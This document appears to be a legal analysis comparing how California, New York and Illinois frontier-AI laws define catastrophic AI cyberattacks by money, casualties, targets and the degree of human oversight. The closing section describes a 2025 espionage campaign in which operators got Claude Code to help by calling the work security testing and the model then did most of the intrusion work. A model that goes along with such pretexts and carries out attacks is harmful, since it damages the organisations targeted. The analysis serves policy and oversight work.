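# Money and casualty thresholds for AI cyberattacks in US state law, and whether they could define an international red line

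## The state laws and their cyberattack clauses

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most powerful general-purpose AI models. All three laws require the companies that build these models to publish how they assess and control the risk of a catastrophe, and to report certain incidents to a state agency. They define a catastrophe in nearly identical words, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss, caused in one of a few listed ways. One is a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without human supervision.

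The idea comes from California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. SB 1047 used a lower dollar figure, 500 million, or "mass casualties", and its rule on cyberattacks covered only critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously weaken security, the economy, public health or safety. In the comparisons that follow, the severity threshold is the amount of harm, in money or casualties, at which a legal rule begins to apply. A route is one of the listed ways a model can cause that harm. The cyberattack clause is the part of each definition that covers harm done through cyberattacks.

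### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. That text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars, and some expensive adaptations of them.

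Before training such a model, a developer would have had to install cybersecurity protections, build the means to shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", the bill's term for harm above the severity threshold, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The Attorney General could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing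 power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers capable of training a covered model, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen regulations under the act.

The severity threshold therefore mattered a great deal in SB 1047. A company's freedom to sell its product could have depended on whether a foreseeable cyberattack would cost $400 million or $600 million.

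Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that selecting models by the cost and scale of their training could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for holding even the basic functions of a large system to strict standards. He wrote that any such law should rest on empirical evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

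In his veto message, Newsom did not object to the $500 million figure, the "mass casualties" criterion or the cyberattack clause, so the veto is poor evidence that SB 1047 set its severity threshold in the wrong place.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the group's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as narrower than SB 1047 and as relying on transparency to secure safety.

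SB 53 became even narrower over the summer. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the hearing of 11 September, lists the concessions to opponents. The bill dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. It raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

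The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the act as a way to build public trust while innovation continues. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described it as a new baseline for transparency.

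The enacted text of California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers any "frontier developer", a person or company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions. A "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, has heavier duties. It must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of those assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. False statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

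SB 53 does not forbid companies to release dangerous models. The term "catastrophic risk", which replaced "critical harm", determines what a company must assess, disclose and, when an incident actually occurs, report. A mistake about the severity threshold therefore matters less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047, because a risk below the threshold is exempt only from these requirements, while under SB 1047 it could have been exempt from a ban. Any comparison of the two dollar figures has to allow for this difference. California doubled the dollar threshold when it moved to milder consequences, although a legislature might reasonably set a lower threshold for requiring a report on a product than for prohibiting it.

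SB 53 uses the same computing-power threshold that Newsom had criticised, 10^26 operations. The act provides for revising this threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The act schedules no such review for the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds.

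### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature was working on its own bill at the same time. The state Senate passed Senator Andrew Gounardes's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). The bill's first version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It used the term "critical harm", barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm, and allowed penalties of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones.

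Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments followed in March 2026. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole article and substitutes one modeled on California's SB 53, with that law's definition of catastrophic risk in place of critical harm. The new article drops the ban on deployment and lowers the maximum penalties to 1 million and 3 million dollars. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. New York's requirements are stricter than California's in one respect, because a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

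Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported that the bill's drafters modelled it on the California and New York laws, and that Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that he signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. They also say its main novelty is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state had required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the close match in definitions and thresholds as a sign that a common state model is emerging.

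The match holds up against the statute. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the severity threshold, the cyberattack clause and the three exclusions repeat SB 53 word for word, apart from numbering and punctuation. The differences lie in the surrounding definitions:

- A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others. California and New York exempt access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. Illinois adds "researching".
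- In California and New York, a frontier developer includes someone who has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. Illinois omits the reference to intention, which leaves some doubt about a company that has started a training run but not yet crossed the line.
- Illinois and New York define "person" with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's own list of definitions has no entry for the word. On its natural reading, the phrase leaves out a government that trains a model itself.

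None of these affects how much harm or what kind of attack counts, but the last one would matter a good deal to anyone borrowing the text for an international agreement.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate first passed it, sets the same penalties as New York's act. Both states also direct an agency to recommend updates to the act as a whole, so officials there could propose a different severity threshold.

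### The clauses side by side

The cyberattack clause went through several drafts before it reached the form that three states now share. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), written by its staff, summarises the earliest version covered here, which the committee heard on 2 April 2024. By June, the clause had gained a measure of casualties and a rule for adding incidents together, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) shows.

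| Text | Target | Model's role | Human oversight | Money | People | Grouping of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, version of 20 March 2024, heard in April | Critical infrastructure | Enables harm that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without it | No condition | At least $500 million in damage | No measure for cyberattacks | None in the committee's summary |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Critical infrastructure | None specified in the clause | No condition | At least $500 million in damage | "Mass casualties" | A single incident or "multiple related incidents" |
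| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Critical infrastructure | Conducts the attack or provides "precise instructions" for it | No condition | At least $500 million in damage | "Mass casualties" | "A cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | Any; no separate cyberattack clause | Engages in conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it | "No meaningful human intervention" | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | No rule |
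| SB 53 as amended, 8 July 2025 | Any | Able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | No condition | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025; RAISE Act as amended, March 2026; Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Any | Engages in conduct that is a cyberattack | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | "Single incident" |

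The table shows that successive versions of the clause covered more targets but fewer ways of using a model in an attack. SB 1047's clause protected only critical infrastructure, whereas SB 53's has no limit on the target. But SB 1047 also covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions, and the July draft of SB 53 covered one that could "assist". The enacted text includes neither provision. The cyberattack clause that three states have now adopted therefore doesn't cover an attack in which a person directs the model, however destructive the attack is.

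That change came late, between July and September. The July bill had a list of "dangerous capabilities" in which cyberattacks and crimes were separate items, and only the item on crimes had a condition of limited human intervention. By September the drafters had moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk, merged the two items, and put both under a stricter condition of no meaningful oversight. The committee's September analysis describes the move as part of "narrowing and refining various definitions". The committee's list of changes has no separate entry for the loss of "assist" or the drop from 100 people to 50. Lowering the number of victims broadens the definition, contrary to the general trend of narrowing it.

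New York's first text covered cyberattacks without naming them. It would have covered an unsupervised model breaking into a bank's systems because a human who did the same would have committed a crime. Besides its cyberattack clause, SB 1047 had a similar general provision for criminal conduct and a catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity". It could therefore also cover some attacks on targets other than critical infrastructure.

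### How the parts of the definition fit together

SB 1047 attached a severity threshold to each route separately. SB 53 states the threshold once, at the front, and applies it to all of them. Reduced to its logic, the definition of catastrophic risk in the enacted California text, and so in the New York and Illinois texts, runs as follows:

> a foreseeable and material risk
> **AND** (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured **OR** more than $1 billion in property damage or loss)
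> **AND** (expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon **OR** an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime **OR** evasion of the developer's or user's control)
> **AND NOT** (any exclusion)

The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft. Harm also counts toward the severity threshold only if the developer's work on the model contributed materially to it and it arose from a single incident. The exclusions cover information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to that harm.

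The definition applies only when all of its conditions are met, as some hypothetical cases show. Suppose a developer can foresee that its model, running unsupervised, might break into a chain of hospitals and cause $200 million of damage without hurting anyone. This is one of the routes to harm that the definition covers, but the harm is below the threshold. If a criminal gang might instead use the model under close direction for an attack costing $5 billion, the harm is far above the threshold, but the cyberattack clause does not apply because the model is supervised. A model that escapes its developer's control but could foreseeably do only a little damage also falls below the threshold. The $5 billion attack would meet the definition only if the model might carry it out unsupervised and in a single incident, and even then a lawful operation by a federal agency would be exempt.

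A catastrophic risk must both meet the severity threshold and involve one of the routes. Each part contains its own "or", so a summary can easily make them look like one list of alternatives, which would wrongly count any unsupervised cyberattack, or any billion-dollar loss involving AI, as a catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee's synopsis of September 2025 shortens the definition to risks that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". This omits serious injuries and all the routes, though the same document gives the full definition two pages later.

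An international red line on AI is a limit on the behaviour or capability of AI systems that countries agree not to cross or let others cross. Cyberattacks range from nuisances to blackouts, and governments carry out some themselves, so a red line against all AI cyberattacks would cover many that no government would treat as a breach. The drafters of a red line need a measure of severity to separate the attacks they mean to forbid from the rest, and the US state laws already provide one in legal form.

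## Which attacks and targets the laws cover

SB 53's cyberattack clause does not say what counts as a "cyberattack", and the word is not among the twelve terms, such as "deploy" and "model weight", in the act's list of definitions as AGORA reproduces it. SB 1047 did not define the word either, but it did define the targets that its cyberattack clause protected. SB 53 has no target requirement, so only the meaning of "cyberattack" separates an attack from other computer problems.

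### Definitions a court or agency could borrow

Developers have to interpret the word first, because they must decide which risks to assess and report. SB 53 does not expressly give any state agency the power to define it for them. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal reporting rules that developers can follow instead of the state's, and those rules could include a federal definition.

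A court would probably begin with the ordinary meaning of the word, then look at the rest of the act and its history, but these offer limited help. The legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection plainly had a wide range of victims in mind, as its September 2025 analysis mentions attacks on people, organisations and critical infrastructure such as power grids. Neither text specifies what has to happen to a computer for it to count as an attack.

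The state's main computer crime statute, the California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024), doesn't use the word "cyberattack". It lists fourteen offences, which include destroying data without permission, shutting authorised users out of a service, introducing a virus and merely entering a computer system without permission. If a court used the whole list to define "cyberattack" in SB 53, logging in to a stranger's account without permission would count as one. This would do little harm in practice, since the severity threshold would still exclude nearly all such intrusions.

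Every offence in section 502 requires a person to act "knowingly", and it is unclear what that means for a model. SB 53 avoids this problem for murder, assault, extortion and theft by covering conduct that would be one of those crimes if a human had committed it. The law's wording doesn't apply that test to "cyberattack", so a court that used section 502 to define the term would have to add the test itself.

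The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, also does not use the word "cyberattack". Its closest concept is "damage", which means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Wiping files and knocking a service offline both qualify. But the damage must be to a "protected computer", and a machine outside the United States generally qualifies only if its use affects US commerce or communications. If a court applied the whole federal scheme to SB 53, it would therefore add a territorial limit that SB 53's text lacks. It would also add an exemption for authorised police and intelligence work, including work by state and local police, whereas SB 53 exempts only lawful activity of the federal government.

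The *Cyber Attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives four definitions of the term. One comes from military doctrine and requires "noticeable denial effects", such as disruption or destruction. The second depends on the attacker's purpose. Under the third, an attempt to gain unauthorised access is enough, and the fourth covers "any kind of malicious activity" with certain aims. In the introduction to its *Glossary*, NIST cautions readers not to treat the entries as official or preferred definitions. A court could cite the glossary as evidence of how specialists use the term, but would still have to choose among the four definitions.

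California has in fact defined "cyberattack" once, in a 2022 law that requires school authorities to report such attacks. Under the California Education Code's *Section 35265* (2022), the word means either of two things:

- the alteration, deletion, damage or destruction of a computer system, network, program or data "caused by unauthorized access"
- the unauthorised denial of access to legitimate users

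The school law's wording is very close to section 502's definition of "injury", so a court might reach much the same result under either statute. The first draft of the school law, the California Legislature's *CA AB2355*, was wider and included attempts. Schools send their reports to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal-CSIC, *Reporting Cyberattacks*, 2023). The same office receives incident reports under SB 53.

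This makes the school definition the most natural one to borrow, but it is written to apply only to that part of the Education Code and, according to the section's heading, is in effect only until 1 January 2027.

Section 502 and three of NIST's four entries cover spying that leaves a system undamaged, but the school and military definitions do not. The candidates also differ on damage by a model that had permission to be inside the system. Suppose an electricity company gives a model the passwords to its control software and leaves it to run alone, and the model deletes settings that keep the grid stable. The first part of the school definition doesn't fit, because the access was authorised. Section 502 has an offence that fits better, because it depends on whether the person had permission to alter the data. The federal act also has an offence of causing damage without authorisation. If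 the deletion was a by-product of another task, the NIST definitions that depend on purpose, attempt or malice would probably exclude it, while the military definition, which depends on effects, would include it. SB 53 might still cover the case through its separate provision for models that evade control.

For many attacks, it makes no difference how "cyberattack" is defined, because the cyberattack and crime parts of SB 53's clause overlap. Locking a company's files and demanding a ransom is extortion, and breaking into a bank and moving the money out is theft. Both parts of the clause have the same severity threshold and the same condition on human oversight, so a developer gains nothing by arguing that such an attack was not a "cyberattack". The definition matters most for sabotage in which the attacker destroys or disables systems without taking or demanding anything, because no crime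 on SB 53's list covers it unless it also amounts to murder or assault.

### SB 1047's definition of critical infrastructure

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), instead defined critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. Physical and virtual assets, systems and networks qualified if their loss would have a "debilitating effect" on public health, on safety, or on people's physical or economic security "in the state".

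The definition derives from one that Congress enacted in the USA PATRIOT Act, weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That text, in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. California's wording is even closer to a paraphrase used by CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI reproduces this paraphrase, which shares the phrases "assets, systems, and networks" and "debilitating effect" with California's definition.

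California's main change was to refer to the state instead of the nation. This broadened the clause in one way, because a water system serving southern California could qualify without being vital to the whole country. It also limited the clause to systems that matter to California. The limit depends on where the effects would fall, so a power station in Oregon could qualify if Californians depended on it, but a Texan water system probably could not. The bill left open whether the effect had to be debilitating for California as a whole or only for some community within it.

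Federal experience suggests that such a definition is hard to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a national database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and came to include petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its light rail system as a single asset, while New York City entered its subway stations separately. Judges apply a similar definition when sentencing people for computer crimes, but they have the facts of a completed attack, whereas a developer under SB 1047 would have had to apply the definition in advance to whatever targets a future attacker might choose.

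### Three attacks under both laws

The cases below assume that a model meeting both laws' technical tests carries out the attack without supervision, and that the harm passes both severity thresholds. The cases therefore differ mainly in the kind of attack and its target.

Three clauses of SB 1047 might apply: the cyberattack clause, a crime clause and a catch-all. The crime clause covered conduct by a model acting with limited human oversight that resulted in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. The conduct also had to be a Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. Hacking is a crime under section 502 of the Penal Code, so this clause could cover hacking of almost any target. The catch-all covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

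| Attack | SB 1047: cyberattack clause | SB 1047: crime clause | SB 1047: catch-all | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's power grid | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| A car manufacturer's factories | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| A hospital abroad | No | Probably, if the attack has a link to California | Possibly | Yes |

**The power grid.** A long blackout across California is a clear case of a debilitating effect in the state. The crime clause would also apply, because the California Penal Code has separate offences for damaging or disrupting "public safety infrastructure" computers, which include those of gas and electric utilities. Under SB 53, an outsider's attack that disabled the grid would be a cyberattack on any of the candidate definitions.

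Suppose the model shuts down a car manufacturer's production systems for several weeks. CISA's *Critical Manufacturing Sector Landscape* includes car makers in one of the sectors that the federal government treats as critical, so a lawyer could argue that these systems are critical infrastructure. But SB 1047's test was the effect on California, and the loss of one manufacturer's output would hurt workers and suppliers without necessarily debilitating the state's economy. CISA has also moved away from treating whole industries as critical. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, it now looks for the specific systems whose compromise would do the most damage. An attack that disabled cars on California's roads could be treated differently, because it would threaten public safety.

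The crime clause would cover the factory attack without this argument. The catch-all probably would not cover it, since a large commercial loss is not obviously a harm to public safety and security. SB 53 covers the attack whether or not the manufacturer is critical, if enough of the loss counts as damage to property.

If an AI model disables a hospital in Germany and patients die, SB 1047's cyberattack clause doesn't apply, because the effects are not in California. It's less clear whether the bill's crime clause applies. Section 502 treats someone who breaks into a computer in another jurisdiction as having acted in both places, so an attack launched from servers in California could be a California crime, but one launched from servers in Virginia might not be. The answer would depend largely on whether a court required only that the conduct be the type California treats as a crime, or also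 that California could have prosecuted it.

The catch-all had no express territorial limit, and mass deaths in a hospital are plainly a grave harm to public safety. A court might still have hesitated to assume that a state legislature meant "public" to include people in another country. SB 53 doesn't use that wording. It counts people and property without saying where they must be, so it covers the German hospital as fully as one in Los Angeles. The missing definition is the main threat to that result, because a court that borrowed the federal concept of a "protected computer" would have to decide whether the hospital's machines affected US commerce or communications.

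The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed had no cyberattack clause and would have dealt with all three attacks through its general crime clause. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) lists only one other route to critical harm, weapons. The act therefore needed no definition of "cyberattack" or test for critical targets. It relied on offences that New York courts already knew how to apply, although the hospital case would have raised the same question about crimes committed elsewhere.

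### The effect of dropping the target requirement

California appears to have widened its coverage less between 2024 and 2025 than the two cyberattack clauses alone suggest. SB 1047's crime clause already covered unsupervised attacks on factories and other ordinary businesses, because they would be crimes under section 502. Under SB 1047, an attack needed either a critical target or a model acting with little oversight. SB 53 requires the absence of meaningful oversight whatever the target, even when a person directs a model against the power grid.

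The gain is clearest for attacks abroad, where SB 1047's coverage was in doubt. Developers also no longer have to sort possible victims into critical and ordinary ones. That task partly duplicated the severity threshold, because deciding whether a system is critical means estimating how much harm its loss would cause, and SB 1047 also set a threshold for the harm caused by the attack. Federal officials trying to list critical assets came to use harm thresholds too. After 2009, the Congressional Research Service reports, they assessed each proposed asset against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and effects on national security.

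The change did not weaken protection for essential services against unsupervised attacks, because SB 1047 covered attacks on critical infrastructure only if the harm also reached the severity threshold.

The loss of the catch-all matters more. If a model disabled emergency telephone lines across several states for two days, the harm to public safety could be grave even if investigators tied only 30 deaths to the failure and found little damaged property. Under SB 1047, a court could have considered whether this harm was comparable to mass casualties, but the attack falls below the threshold in SB 53. The catch-all was vague, so developers could not be sure which harms it included. That was a serious drawback in SB 1047, which could forbid the release of a model. It would have been easier to tolerate in SB 53, where the consequence is a duty to assess and report.

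## How much human involvement takes an attack outside the laws

California, New York and Illinois share a cyberattack clause that covers any target, but only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". AGORA's copy of SB 53 does not define "meaningful". The people behind a serious cyberattack usually keep some control over it, so the clause's coverage depends heavily on how that word is interpreted.

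### Conducting, instructing and assisting

A model can carry out an attack itself, give a person instructions for one, or help with part of the work, such as correcting a program a person wrote. SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack on critical infrastructure. The word "precise" excluded general explanations of how such attacks work. It is less clear whether the phrase covered a model that wrote a complete attack program for a person to run, since a finished program is more a tool than a set of instructions.

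The July 2025 draft of SB 53 removed that doubt. It covered a model with the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and writing the program is plainly assistance. Much smaller help, such as explaining an error message to someone during an attack, is also assistance, but the draft separately required a material contribution to the harm, which would have excluded trivial cases.

The enacted text covers a model "engaging in conduct" that "is" a cyberattack. By most definitions, a model that writes a program for a person to launch has not carried out a cyberattack. The clause therefore applies only if the model carries out the attack itself and no human meaningfully oversees it. Even if a court set a very high bar for meaningful oversight, the clause would still not cover a model that only assisted a person's attack.

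The definition still covers "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large developer must therefore consider whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the cyberattack clause does not require it to consider whether the model could help someone shut down a water system.

Some assistance might still fall under the clause's list of crimes. The crime clauses in SB 1047 and both of New York's 2025 texts expressly included aiding and abetting, while SB 53 lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft. But section 31 of the California Penal Code treats anyone who aids a crime as a principal in it, so a court could hold that a model helping with an extortion scheme engages in conduct that would be extortion if a human did it. Even then, the clause would apply only if the model helped without meaningful human oversight, which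 is hard to show when a person is asking for the help.

### From "limited" to "no meaningful"

The condition on human involvement began as part of the general rules on crime, and only the final version of SB 53 applied it to cyberattacks by name.

| Text | Condition on human involvement | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Crimes, but not the separate clause on critical infrastructure |
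| RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | "Limited human intervention" | Crimes, which include hacking |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | "No meaningful human intervention" | Crimes, which include hacking |
| SB 53 as amended, 8 July 2025 | "Limited human intervention" | Crimes, but not cyberattacks |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025, and later the New York and Illinois acts | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Cyberattacks and the listed crimes |

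The New York State Senate's text of March 2025 covered a model acting with "limited" human intervention. By June, New York had narrowed this to "no meaningful" human intervention, and California made the same change later in the summer.

Supervision can be both limited and meaningful. Suppose a criminal checks on an attack once a day and decides each time whether to continue. That is limited supervision, so SB 1047's crime clause would have applied. It may also be meaningful supervision, in which case SB 53 does not apply. The change in wording excluded all attacks with limited but meaningful human supervision.

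SB 53's phrase "no meaningful oversight, intervention, or supervision" requires all three to be absent, so any one of them, if meaningful, takes an attack outside the clause. Someone who watches an entire attack without acting exercises oversight but does not intervene. The RAISE Act as first passed would have covered that attack, but SB 53 probably does not.

Summaries tend to omit this difference. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shortens California's phrase to "no meaningful human intervention", wording New York has since abandoned. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the whole item as "autonomous cyberattack". That label fits the typical case but does not help a developer with borderline ones.

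SB 1047 and the early New York texts also used a different test of autonomy. Their lists of reportable safety incidents all included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided that the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. That test depends on what the user asked for, while SB 53's depends on whether anyone was in control. If a criminal orders an attack and then goes to sleep, the model is doing what a user requested, but arguably nobody is supervising it. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents has no equivalent of the older test.

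### Who asked for the change

The public record shows roughly when California changed the wording, but not who proposed the change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed a marked-up version of the bill for its hearing on 16 July 2025. The committee's amendments rewrote much of the definition of catastrophic risk and altered the list of crimes, but kept "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention". Both phrases were gone by 5 September.

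The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups made the clearest objection to them, in a letter that the committee quoted in July. The groups complained that the bill's list of dangerous capabilities included things that existing software could already do, and gave those two phrases as examples. They asked for a focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies pose. They also suggested that companies' safety protocols should ideally leave out some categories of risk, including blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats.

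The enacted bill also addresses several of the letter's other requests. The coalition objected to counting a whole "scheme, or course of conduct" and wanted to exclude publicly available data and contributions that were not material. The bill still covers cyberattacks, extortion and theft, but only when no human is meaningfully in charge, which looks like a compromise between the coalition's position and the July draft. The sequence of events is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. California's drafters could also have followed New York's bill, which had passed in June with the phrase "no meaningful human intervention."

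Reporters looked for the source of the late changes but did not find it. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group in the coalition. When the newspaper asked who made individual edits and why, Wiener's office said it could not answer. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry was making its complaints mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles, which would help explain why there is so little written record of the negotiation.

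The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that it met again on 11 September because the Assembly had substantially amended the bill on the floor (CalMatters hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The committee's new analysis gave no specific reason for the oversight phrase. The passages the committee quoted from the coalition's next letter mentioned neither of the old phrases, and the coalition thanked Wiener for improving the bill.

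### Two readings of "meaningful"

Meaningful oversight could require only that a human directs the attack, or it could require a human who understands what the model is doing and can stop each step.

| What the human does | SB 1047's crime clause ("limited") | SB 53, direction reading | SB 53, control reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands and approves every step | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
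| Approves the main stages and leaves the rest to the model | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Gives one order and never checks again | Covered | Not covered, if the order counts as direction | Covered |
| Never asks for the attack | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The drafting history favours the direction reading. A legislature that replaces "limited" with "no meaningful" presumably wants the clause to cover fewer attacks, and the control reading would barely change its coverage. The ordinary meaning of "supervision" also supports the direction reading, since a gang leader who chooses the victims and decides when to stop is supervising the work even without following the technical details.

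But the word "meaningful" must add something, because the drafters could have written "no human oversight" if any human involvement were enough. The committee also stressed in its explanation of the bill, which it repeated in September, that models can operate "with minimal or no human prompting". The word "minimal" suggests that a little prompting does not take an attack outside the clause. So the direction reading is weakest where a person gives a single order and has no further involvement.

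The RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025, also gives some support to a stricter standard. In that version, the New York State Senate included a rule for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor". Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. If every human who directed a model to attack a victim supplied "meaningful human intervention", this rule would rarely have applied to the part of the definition on crimes. But it could still have applied to the part on weapons, and New York later repealed it, so this support is modest.

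The control reading also has a practical problem. Models work much faster than people can follow, so if meaningful oversight means being able to understand and stop each step, hardly any attack by a capable model would have it. The condition would then exclude almost no attacks from the laws. A court would probably adopt an intermediate reading and ask whether human decisions shaped the course of the attack.

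It would also have to decide whose oversight counts, because SB 53 refers only to "human" oversight. Companies that run models on their own servers often monitor how customers use the models. If this monitoring were enough, a developer could argue that no attack through its service was unsupervised. That argument is weak when the monitors missed the attack, but stronger when they noticed it and acted slowly.

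The three states could interpret "meaningful" differently even though their laws use identical wording. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the amended RAISE Act, so it could define the term by regulation. California's agencies lack that general power, so a court or new legislation would have to define it there.

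### The spying campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it believed the Chinese government sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models, to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The operators got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

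Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. They chose the targets at the start and later approved the move from gathering information to breaking in, the use of stolen login details, and the selection of data to take.

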